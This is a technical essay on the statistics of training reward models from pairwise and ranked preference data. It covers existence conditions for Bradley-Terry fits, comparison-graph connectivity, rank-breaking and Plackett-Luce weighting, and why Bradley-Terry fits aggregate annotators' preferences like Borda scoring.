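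An undefeated response violates Ford's condition. Raising its score always makes its wins more probable, and with no losses to offset this, the score grows without limit. A group of responses that never loses to the rest also violates the condition. If B had won all nine comparisons with C, neither C nor D would have a win over A or B, and the gap between the two halves of the chain would become infinite. With the true strengths, this happens by chance about 2.6 percent of the time. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, a connected set of comparisons is not enough, and a developer can check Ford's condition only after seeing who won.

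If no comparisons join two groups, the data determine the scores within each group but not the gap between the groups, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

Most reward-model datasets fall far short of Ford's condition. Fang and colleagues list Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with about 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears only once. If each response had its own free score, every winner's score would go to infinity, and no two prompts would be connected. A reward model avoids this by computing all the scores with one function of the prompt and the response. Fang and colleagues explain that the prompts then don't need to be connected, because the task is to learn a function from many local comparisons. Training on one pair also affects the model's scores for similar text elsewhere.

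This helps only to the extent that the function is limited. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* links whether a solution exists to whether some set of scores puts every observed winner above its loser. If a neural network can score every winner above its loser in its training pairs, scaling up all its scores always raises the likelihood, so developers have to stop training early or penalise large scores.

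### What regularisation does

Ridge regularisation subtracts (ρ/2) · Σ s(i)² from ℓ, where ρ sets the size of the penalty. This adds a term −ρ · s(i) to the gradient for each response, so an undefeated response's score stops rising where the penalty offsets its surplus of wins. Another method is to add fictitious comparisons. Suppose P has beaten Q in all five of their comparisons. With one fictitious win for each side, the fitted odds are 6 to 1, and with half a win each, they are 11 to 1. Both are finite, but the size of P's lead depends mostly on how many fictitious wins the developer adds.

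A ridge penalty also gives a unique answer when no comparisons link one group of items to another, because it centres each group's scores at zero. Without the nine comparisons between B and C, the ridge fit to the chain ties A with C and B with D. The output looks like a complete ranking, but the data contain no information about how A and B compare with C and D.

Even when the graph is connected, a penalty can bring back the bias that the model was meant to remove. With all 189 comparisons in the chain, any ρ above about 2.4 ranks C above B. A heavy penalty keeps every predicted probability near one half, so the scores become roughly proportional to each response's wins minus losses, which depend on which responses it was compared with. Only nine comparisons link B and C, so there is little data to counteract the penalty. A developer who uses a penalty should check whether the order changes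 with a smaller ρ.

Similarity between items can make up for some missing comparisons. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (Varma, Jain and Gilbert, 2020) ranks items by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The walk can get stuck when comparisons are scarce, so the method spreads each result to items with similar features, assuming that similar items would fare alike. A reward model's shared function relies on the same assumption, and both produce errors when responses that look alike differ in quality.

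### Error on a poorly connected graph

A finite solution can still be inaccurate. When the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, with only one path between any two responses, the fit matches every observed win rate exactly. The estimated score gap between neighbours is the logarithm of wins over losses, and its variance is roughly 1/(N · p · (1 − p)), where N is the number of comparisons between them and p is the true chance of winning. For the chain, this gives a variance of 0.05 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.05 for C and D. The gap between A and D is the sum of these three gaps, so its variance is 0.6, and five sixths of that comes from the nine comparisons between B and C.

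If the comparisons were repeated with the same underlying strengths, the fit would wrongly rank C above B about 14 percent of the time. This happens whenever C wins at least five of their nine comparisons. Another 90 comparisons of A with B would not change that probability, and would reduce the variance of the estimated gap between A and D only from 0.6 to 0.575. Nine more comparisons of B with C would reduce that variance to 0.35.

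*ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the largest error in any response's score. The bound depends on the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, which has a line between every two responses that someone compared. If each response is given a number, with the numbers adding up to zero and their squares adding up to one, the algebraic connectivity is the smallest possible sum of squared differences between responses joined by a line. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if only a few lines join its parts.

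When every pair of n responses is compared, one comparison per pair is enough for the largest error to approach zero as n grows. If all the comparisons involve one central response, each compared pair needs somewhat more than log n comparisons. In a chain, each compared pair needs more than n log n, because errors add up from one end to the other.

Li and colleagues' general bound is worst for a "barbell", two groups with every pair compared inside each and a single pair joining them. There it requires more than n⁵ log n comparisons in total. This is partly because the bound is loose, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers' results imply a smaller one. A better design needs only about n² comparisons. Each pair inside the groups is compared once and the joining pair n times, the parts are fitted separately, and one group's scores are shifted to line up with the other's.

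In simulations with overlapping groups of 50 items, separate fits joined in this way usually had a smaller error than a joint fit to all the data. Part of the joint fit's larger error may come from the ridge penalty Li and colleagues used in it, which pulls the groups' scores together, as it does in the chain.

The error also grows when the compared responses are very unequal. A comparison that one side wins 90 percent of the time carries about a third as much information about the gap as an even one. Such pairs are easy to rank, but measuring the gap between them takes many comparisons.

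### What the fit recovers without true strengths

All of these results assume that true strengths exist, but annotators with different values may produce preferences that no set of strengths can reproduce. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start instead from the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that the data favour one response over the other, and ask what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from these probabilities.

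Their central theorem splits the training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, into a constant and a weighted sum of divergences. For a finite dataset with observed win rate q(i, j) = W(i, j)/N(i, j), it reads

−ℓ = constant + Σ N(i, j) · KL(q(i, j) ‖ P(i beats j)), with each pair counted once.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The proof groups the wins and losses of each pair. Together they contribute N(i, j) times a cross-entropy to the loss, and a cross-entropy is the divergence plus a term that does not depend on the scores. Fitting the model therefore finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by its coverage. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes a 1998 method by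 Hastie and Tibshirani that already minimised the same kind of weighted sum. Pukdee and colleagues extend it to score functions over prompts and work out the consequences for preference data.

If some set of scores can reproduce all the preference probabilities, every divergence can be zero at once. With unlimited data, the fit then recovers the right probability for every pair that appears in the data, whatever the weights. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. They compare A with B and B with C 90 times each, and only the number of comparisons between A and C varies.

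| Comparisons of A with C | Fitted P(A beats B) and P(B beats C) | Fitted P(A beats C) | Actual preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With no comparisons of A and C, the fit matches both observed pairs perfectly but is badly wrong about A and C, and the error can't be detected from the data. With nine, the data contradict the prediction for A and C, but the fit adjusts only slightly because the other two pairs are compared more often. With 90, all three responses tie. The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so the group ranking depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect. A developer can reweight the pairs afterwards, but this doesn't help if a pair has no comparisons.

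Pukdee and colleagues also state that for a Bradley-Terry model to be exact, the odds between any two compared responses must equal a ratio h(i)/h(j), where h is a positive number assigned to each response. One way to guarantee this is to draw the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as preferred to how often it appears as rejected. They warn that creating the preferred response by editing the rejected one strongly violates independence, so the model may fit such data poorly.

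The Bradley-Terry model can fit well even when winners and losers are dependent. In the chain of four, A is never compared with C, which could not happen if winners and losers were drawn independently from the same pool, yet the model fits the chain perfectly. This does not contradict the theorem, which implies only that whenever the model is exact, some independent way of drawing pairs would give the same preference probabilities.

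An experiment with artificial data confirms that more comparisons do not fix a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues altered preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached these scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the altered ones.

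### Margin and connectivity

For limited data, Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how many pairs a reward model puts in the right order. The margin is the true difference between two responses' scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the order comes out right. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores on the responses that matter at test time. It is low if two score functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still differ widely on the test responses. For any threshold k above zero, their bound is

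accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − constant × complexity/(k² × connectivity).

The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

When every response to one prompt has its own free score, connectivity is the number of responses times the algebraic connectivity, with each line weighted by its coverage. In the chain of four, spreading the same 189 comparisons evenly over the three links would raise connectivity more than fourfold, and spreading them evenly over all six pairs would raise it almost fifteenfold.

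Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors with 16 artificial items and a small neural network. Spacing the target scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mainly when comparisons were few and on the pairs whose scores had been closest. They also varied the quality of the rejected responses. Connectivity fell when these responses were very bad or very good. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

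The researchers then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model from Meta. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, after relabelling its test pairs with another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
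|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two datasets that focus on safety, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity to the test data. UltraFeedback, which had the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, did best, but it also had the advantage of matching the test set. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins in the table also come from the models, whereas the theory concerns the true margins, which can't be observed in real preference data. Connectivity is the more practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training to see whether the collected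 pairs cover the comparisons the reward model will have to make.

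## From rankings of several responses to training pairs

The Bradley-Terry model describes comparisons of two responses, but an annotator can rank several at once. Developers therefore use rank-breaking, which replaces a ranking with the pairwise comparisons it implies. The pairs from one ranking depend on each other, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. Some ways of choosing which pairs to keep give wrong scores no matter how many rankings are collected.

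### InstructGPT's slates

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI included all of these pairs in the reward model's training loss.

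When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each response in a slate of nine belongs to eight pairs, and shuffling scatters those pairs, so one pass can update the model eight times on the same text. The researchers instead processed all the pairs from a slate together, as one item in a training batch. This stopped the overfitting and improved validation accuracy considerably. Training also took less computation, since the model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs.

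Batching alone would still let long rankings dominate, because a slate of nine adds six times as many terms to the loss as a slate of four. The loss for one slate therefore averages over its pairs:

loss = −[2/(K(K − 1))] · Σ log P(i beats j),

where the sum runs over every pair in which the annotator ranked i above j. Each slate now has a total weight of one, whatever its length.

Lambert says developers now typically do the same, keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging them. Averaging changes nothing for comparisons of two responses, but it matters for longer rankings such as CoVal's.

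### The Plackett-Luce likelihood

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It treats an annotator as picking the best response from the slate, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available. Write g(1), …, g(m) for the strengths of the responses in first to last place. The probability of a complete ranking is then

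P(ranking) = Π g(j)/(g(j) + g(j + 1) + … + g(m)), for j = 1 to m − 1.

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a top-truncated ranking of the best k, the product stops after k factors, but every denominator still includes the unranked responses, since the annotator saw them and passed them over. With s(j) = log g(j), the log-likelihood of such a list is

ℓ = Σ [s(j) − log(g(j) + … + g(m))], for j = 1 to k.

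Longer ranked lists reduce the number of slates an algorithm needs to find the best item. Saha and Gopalan (2019) showed in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* that ranked lists of length k require about 1/k as many slates as single winners.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are present. Near-copies violate this assumption. Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B, and a developer adds a response almost identical to A. Plackett-Luce predicts that each of the three will win a third of the time. B would more likely still win half the time, and A and its near-copy a quarter each, so a model fitted only to the winners would estimate B to be twice as strong as A. Complete rankings avoid this error because half the annotators would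 still rank A above B.

### Breaking a top-k list into pairs

If the model holds, a developer can turn a top-k list into ordinary pairs without distorting the scores, provided that "ranked beats unranked" is among them. Take three responses with strengths 14, 5 and 1, and annotators who name only the winner. The total strength is 20, so A wins 0.70 of the time, B 0.25 and C 0.05. Each pick becomes two pairs, the winner over each of the others. Out of 100 annotators, the expected counts are:

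| Pair | Picks for the first | Picks for the second | Win rate of the first | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 25 | 70/95 | 14/19 |
| A and C | 70 | 5 | 70/75 | 14/15 |
| B and C | 25 | 5 | 25/30 | 5/6 |

The last two columns are equal because A's chance of winning is 14/20 and B's is 5/20, and the 20 cancels when we look only at annotators who picked one of the two. The same happens at every later step of a longer list while both responses are still available. Longer lists would give biased odds if a developer kept only pairs in which both responses were ranked.

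*Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on choosing which products to offer customers, uses this property to estimate pairwise win rates from single purchases. Its estimates allow each slate to depend on earlier ones, which is useful when a developer decides what to show next as data arrives.

### Selections of pairs that fail

An estimator is consistent if its scores approach the true ones as rankings accumulate. In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) identify which selections of pairs give a consistent estimator when developers choose pairs by position in a complete ranking. Under Plackett-Luce, a selection that compares the response in a given position with any lower-ranked response must compare that response with all lower-ranked ones. Using all pairs satisfies this rule, and so does comparing each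 of the top k responses with every response below it.

Some natural selections don't. Here are the odds that different selections produce for the same three responses, with unlimited complete rankings:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2.8 | 5 | 14 |
| All pairs | 2.8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neighbours only | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Best against worst only | 7 | 6.3 | 44 |
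| First against second only | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Last two only | 2.8 | 5 | 14 |

Neighbours-only selection makes A and C look too close, because the most common ranking is A, B, C, and B's position between them excludes that pair. Best-against-worst selection makes them look too far apart, because it compares them only when one is ranked first and the other last. A developer might prefer such pairs because they look clear-cut, and Devine kept the top and bottom of each merged ranking for a similar reason. In this example every selection still puts A above B above C, but the sizes of the gaps are wrong. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores, not just their order.

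The last row follows from the rule because the second-to-last response has only one response below it. According to an example in the 2014 paper, the first two positions are the only single pair that gives consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce, but this contradicts the paper's theorem and the odds above.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, an earlier paper by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, proved that using only neighbouring pairs gives a consistent estimate only if all strengths are equal. In its simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, an estimator using all pairs had about the same squared error as maximum likelihood, while the neighbours-only estimator did worse. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the neighbours-only estimate did not converge to the reference scores. Those scores came from a maximum-likelihood fit to the same data, which favoured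 maximum likelihood but doesn't explain why neighbours-only did worse than all pairs.

These rules depend on how annotators form their rankings. Plackett-Luce is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each response's score and sorting the results. If the noise is normal instead, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that using all pairs from complete rankings is the only consistent selection. If annotators work from the bottom, rejecting the worst response first, each response must be paired with every response ranked above it. Breaking top-k lists into pairs is therefore safe only to the extent that people choose from the top. Complete rankings with all pairs kept are safe in all three cases, as long as the developer fits the pairwise model that matches the noise.

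### When using every pair is inconsistent

"Full breaking" uses every pair one can read off the data, with equal weight. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove it consistent for complete rankings, but Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, call it inconsistent for general partial orders, where an annotator may leave responses unordered anywhere in the list.

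| What the annotator supplies | Using every readable pair equally |
|---|---|
| A complete ranking of the slate | Consistent |
| The best k in order, the rest unordered below them | Consistent |
| An unordered group with something below it | Inconsistent in general |

All three rows assume Plackett-Luce. The problem in the last row is easy to see if annotators name only the worst of the three responses. C is worst 81.7 percent of the time, B 15.4 percent and A 3.0 percent. Counting each judgement as two wins over the worst response gives odds of 5.1 for A over B, 5.3 for B over C and 27 for A over C. The true odds are 2.8, 5 and 14. The cancellation that gave the correct odds for winner-only data does not occur here, because under Plackett-Luce a response's chance of coming last is not inversely proportional to its strength.

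Ties can create the same problem. An annotator may tie two responses that she would otherwise have ordered. A tie for last place produces an ordinary top-k list, while a tie for first produces an unordered group ranked above the rest.

Khetan and Oh handle such data by looking for separators, which are responses that the annotator ranked against every other response in the slate, with at least one below them. The consistent pairs are those between a separator and the responses below it. In their six-item example, A beats everything, B beats C, both C and D beat E, and E beats F, while D's place relative to B and C is unspecified. This order implies 13 pairs. Only A and E are separators, so six pairs are kept, A over each of the other five items and E over F.

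Dropping tied responses can discard many comparisons. If A and B are tied above C, and C is above D, the ranking orders five pairs, but only C over D remains. An annotator who names only the worst response supplies no usable pair, because all the others are tied. The full likelihood can still use these judgements by summing the probabilities of every complete ranking consistent with them. For nine responses with only the worst named, a direct sum has 40,320 terms.

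In a simulation with slates of 128 items and eight separators at random positions, the error from separator pairs kept falling in proportion to the number of rankings. A rival estimator given the same number of pairs, chosen at random from all those that could be read from the rankings, was inconsistent. However, Khetan and Oh note that an inconsistent estimator can have the smaller error when data is scarce, because its scores vary less from sample to sample. With few rankings per prompt, discarding most of the pairs may therefore do more harm than the bias it removes.

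The theory also requires that the shape of the partial order is fixed in advance, for example when a developer asks every annotator for a top three. Rankings don't meet this condition if annotators decide for themselves where to stop ranking or which responses to tie.

### How much each pair should count

A selection can be consistent and still waste information through poor weighting. Khetan and Oh recommend giving each pair the weight

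1/(K − p),

where K is the slate size and p is the position of the higher response. There are K − p responses below position p, so the pairs from one pick have a total weight of one. This differs both from counting every pair equally and from averaging over the slate as InstructGPT did:

| Weighting | Weight of a nine-response ranking relative to a four-response one | Share of the nine-response ranking's weight on its first pick |
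|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts one | 6 | 22% |
| Average over each slate | 1 | 22% |
| Every pick counts one | 2.7 | 12.5% |

The effect is large when slates differ greatly in size. In one simulation, 1,024 annotators listed their top eight from slates of 128, and 81,920 others made a single pick from smaller slates. When the smaller slates held only two items, they supplied ten elevenths of the picks but 7.5 percent of the pairs. Counting every pair equally made the mean squared error about ten times worse than weighting by pick, because the top-eight lists outweighed the other data. Slates of four to nine are much closer in size, so a reward model should gain far less from weighting by pick.

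Khetan and Oh found that when all slates were the same size, weighting pairs by pick matched maximum likelihood on simulated top-k lists, while weighting them equally did somewhat worse.

The table gives the number of separately judged pairs, spread evenly over the slate, that would measure the scores as well as one ranking. The calculation assumes that the responses are equally strong and that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model.

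| Slate | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with equal pair weights | Worth with weighting by pick | Worth with the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 responses | 6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 9 responses | 36 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

A developer who treats the 36 pairs as independent would therefore understate the variance of the scores by a factor of 3.3. A ranking of nine responses is worth about three rankings of four, so by this measure InstructGPT's averaging gives long rankings too little weight, and counting every pair gives them too much.

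Averaging over each slate stops the prompts with the most responses from dominating what the reward model learns, which is Lambert's reason for doing it. Long slates may also produce worse judgements. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice from psychological research to ask people about no more than seven options, and some of InstructGPT's slates were longer than that.

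### The full likelihood against splitting

A developer with complete rankings can also skip rank-breaking and train directly on the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the InstructGPT method of splitting each ranking into all its pairs. They assume that every slate has K responses, that rankings follow Plackett-Luce, and that the reward is linear (a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response).

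Both methods converge to the true weights. With enough data, the full likelihood gives estimates with lower variance, because splitting rankings into pairs treats dependent pairs as independent. In the equal-strength calculation above, splitting increases the variance by about 6 percent for slates of four and 14 percent for slates of nine. Weighting by pick reduces both increases to about 3 percent.

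The proofs are less clear when data is limited. Zhu and colleagues derive an error bound for the full likelihood that grows with K², while their bound for splitting has no such factor. They think this apparent advantage for splitting probably comes from a loose analysis.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, extend the comparison to slates of different sizes. They prove that the full likelihood, a likelihood using only part of each ranking, and the version that splits rankings into pairs are all consistent if the slates connect the items well enough. They describe the choice as a trade-off between precision and computation. For a neural reward model, the difference in computation hardly matters, because nearly all of it goes into scoring the responses, and either loss requires scoring each response only once.

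Real rankings may not follow Plackett-Luce, which would weaken the argument from smaller variance under that model. Splitting requires only that pairwise preferences follow Bradley-Terry, while the full likelihood also depends on how well the model describes choices among three or more options. On the sushi data, Khetan and Oh used Kendall's correlation to measure how well each fitted order agreed with individual people's rankings. With 500 complete rankings, the full likelihood scored 0.306 and breaking weighted by pick scored 0.291. With 5,000, both scored 0.309. With only each person's top five, the full likelihood scored 0.217 and breaking scored 0.200. These differences are small, and neither method is designed to maximise that correlation.

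Some recent systems train on whole groups of responses. *Language Ranker* (2025) samples 100 responses to each instruction from a language model and trains a small ranker to choose among them. The ranker takes several candidates at once and is trained with a Kullback-Leibler loss over the group. Its training data differs from annotators' rankings because the labels depend on the task and the researchers discard groups that don't contain both good and bad responses. A test that changed only the loss, using a current reward model and the same human rankings, would be more informative, but published tests like this from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The theoretical gain from using a groupwise loss instead of a pairwise one is modest for groups of four responses, and the two losses are identical for groups of two.

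## When Bradley-Terry and Borda produce the same order

If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, Borda scoring and a Bradley-Terry fit rank the responses in the same order, even when the annotators disagree so much that no set of Bradley-Terry strengths could reproduce their preferences. This result requires equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a separate score for each response. Reward-model training usually meets neither condition.

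### The theorem and its proof

Take the responses to one prompt, and let q(i, j) again be the share of comparisons between i and j that i wins. Suppose a developer picks both responses for each comparison from the same distribution, in which response i has probability d(i). Apart from chance, the number of comparisons N(i, j) is then proportional to d(i) · d(j). The Borda score against this distribution is

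b(i) = Σ d(j) · q(i, j), summed over all responses j, with q(i, i) = 1/2.

The score b(i) is the probability that an annotator prefers response i to a random opponent, counting i against itself as a tie. If every response is equally likely to be the opponent, b(i) gives the same order as ordinary Borda scoring.

The theorem has three conditions: N(i, j) is proportional to d(i) · d(j), each response has its own free score, and the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite solution. Under these conditions, s(i) > s(j) exactly when b(i) > b(j).

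The proof, which follows Halpern and colleagues, writes σ(x) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

1. At the best scores, each response's actual wins equal its expected wins: Σ N(i, j) · q(i, j) = Σ N(i, j) · σ(s(i) − s(j)), where both sums leave out j = i.
2. Replace N(i, j) with d(i) · d(j) and divide by d(i). This gives Σ d(j) · q(i, j) = Σ d(j) · σ(s(i) − s(j)).
3. Add d(i)/2 to both sides. The left side becomes b(i). Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right side becomes f(s(i)), where f(t) = Σ d(j) · σ(t − s(j)) over all responses.
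4. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a higher b(i) means a higher s(i).

These steps work even if the preferences do not follow a Bradley-Terry model, and even if they form a cycle. They do require the logistic curve, because step 1 holds only for that curve. A model with normal noise weights the errors on different pairs differently, so its order can differ from Borda's.

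Step 2 depends on coverage. If the mix of opponents differs from one response to another, each response has its own version of f, and comparing b(i) with b(j) no longer shows which score is higher. A developer can check the condition from the counts by confirming that N(A, B) · N(C, D), N(A, C) · N(B, D) and N(A, D) · N(B, C) are all equal for every four responses A, B, C and D. With only three responses, any coverage meets the condition if each pair has at least one comparison.

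With equal coverage, the two orders still match under a ridge penalty, because the penalty adds a multiple of s(i) to the right side, which therefore still rises with s(i). When some responses appear more often than others, step 2 divides the penalty by d(i), so the proof holds only if each response's penalty is proportional to d(i).

The theorem covers the case where several annotators each rank the same whole slate and the developer keeps all the pairs. Coverage is then equal, so Bradley-Terry and Borda give the same order. If the rankings are top-truncated, the developer can make coverage equal by counting each pair an annotator left unordered as half a win for each item. The fit then gives the same order as Borda scoring in which unranked items share the leftover points equally.

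### From Zermelo to reward models

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between actual and expected wins to Zermelo's original paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. H. E. Daniels restated it in 1969, and Thomas Jech did so again in 1983. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the connection between Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking in nearly its present form.

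Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, that each response can take any score, and that the fit includes a ridge penalty. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014, but those results did not deal with hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not in the reward model's input.

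The annotator's identity is one example, and the instruction the annotator received is another. Part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records which response is more helpful and another part records which is less harmful, but the input to a reward model trained on both parts doesn't include which question the annotator was answering. Each q(i, j) is then an average over people and instructions, and the theorem applies to these averages. Training a single reward model on such data therefore aggregates the preferences by Borda's rule, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

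### What the shared order favours

Forty annotators rank three responses as follows.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 14 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 24 to 16 and beats C by 22 to 18. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the term in voting theory for a response that beats every other by majority. B beats C by 36 to 4, so the majorities form the consistent ranking A, B, C.

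Borda scoring gives B 52 points, A 46 and C 22. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 120 comparisons also puts B first, as the theorem requires. With A's score fixed at zero, B gets 0.22 and C gets −0.86. The fitted model predicts that 55 percent of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40 percent do.

B wins because only four annotators put it last, while fourteen put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability. Borda's rule tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly opposes over a response with narrower but more devoted support. This is a reasonable aim for an assistant that must give everyone the same kind of answer. The usual objection is that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that many people love and many others hate.

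Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that Borda scoring can also override an outright majority. In their example, three of five people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although most people's first choice is blue. If the developer removes green, blue beats red by three to two, even though nobody's preference between blue and red has changed. The winner therefore depends on which other responses the developer includes, and near-duplicates of a response can also change it.

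Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single winner with a maximal lottery. This gives each response a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities would get more votes on average in a head-to-head comparison. If there is a Condorcet winner, such as A for the forty annotators, the lottery always chooses it. When three people's rankings form a perfect cycle, each response gets a probability of one third. Borda scoring gives all three responses the same score, and a reward model would probably break the tie by accident during training.

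The colour example doesn't settle which rule is better. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last, so red may be the right compromise if those two feel strongly, but rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues make this point with an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students, who badly need that information. If 80 percent prefer the answer without it, a Bradley-Terry fit to the two answers puts that answer ahead by log 4, about 1.39, however much the other 20 percent lose. Fitting scores to ratings by least squares would instead recover each answer's average value to the users, if they could report it accurately.

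Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case calculation of this loss by Gölz and co-workers. Each annotator values responses between 0 and 1 and compares them with reliability η. The higher η is, the more often she picks the response she values more. The loss is the average value of the best response divided by the average value of the response a rule chooses. For the top response in a Bradley-Terry fit, this ratio can reach about η when η is large, and it never exceeds a constant times η². For a maximal lottery, it is at most about η/2, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio when each annotator makes one comparison. These bounds favour maximal lotteries, but the worst case includes unfavourable coverage as well as unfavourable preferences, and Borda's rule may perform much better on ordinary data.

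Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose seven of the twenty annotators who rank A, B, C submit A, C, B instead. B's total falls from 52 to 45, and A wins with 46. With equal coverage, the Bradley-Terry fit changes in the same way.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in probability. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β · s(i)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here s(i) is the response's score, and β sets how far the language model may move from its starting point. With β = 10, a lead of 0.22 multiplies the odds of producing B instead of A by about nine, although 24 of the 40 annotators prefer A.

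### Taking the majority's choice first

If a developer fits the model to the majority's choice on each pair, every q(i, j) becomes 1 or 0. With equal coverage, a response's Borda score is then its Copeland score, the number of others it beats by majority. A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so the order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and list the method's advantages when every annotator ranks every response. The method puts a Condorcet winner first, reproduces the majorities' ranking whenever they form a consistent one, and satisfies Pareto optimality, which means that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the group ranking does too. Of these properties, fitting the original judgements guarantees only Pareto optimality.

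A Condorcet winner wins every comparison under majority labels, so an unpenalized Bradley-Terry fit to those labels has no finite solution. These are the cases where a developer might want the Copeland rule. A ridge penalty makes the solution finite and, with equal coverage, doesn't change the order.

With majority labels, A's 22 to 18 win over C counts as much as B's 36 to 4 win over C, so a few votes can change the order. Suppose the two annotators who rank B, A, C and one who ranks A, B, C all switch to B, C, A. C then beats A by 21 to 19, the majorities form a cycle, and all three responses tie with one win each. The Borda order stays B, A, C, and the totals for A, B and C change only from 46, 52 and 22 to 42, 53 and 25. When few annotators judge each pair, a close majority may easily depend on who happened to take part.

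Xiao and colleagues use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda's rule violates many voting axioms. If every pair has exactly one label, as is common, each q(i, j) is already 1 or 0, so ordinary training follows the Copeland rule. They prove that such training ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels produce one.

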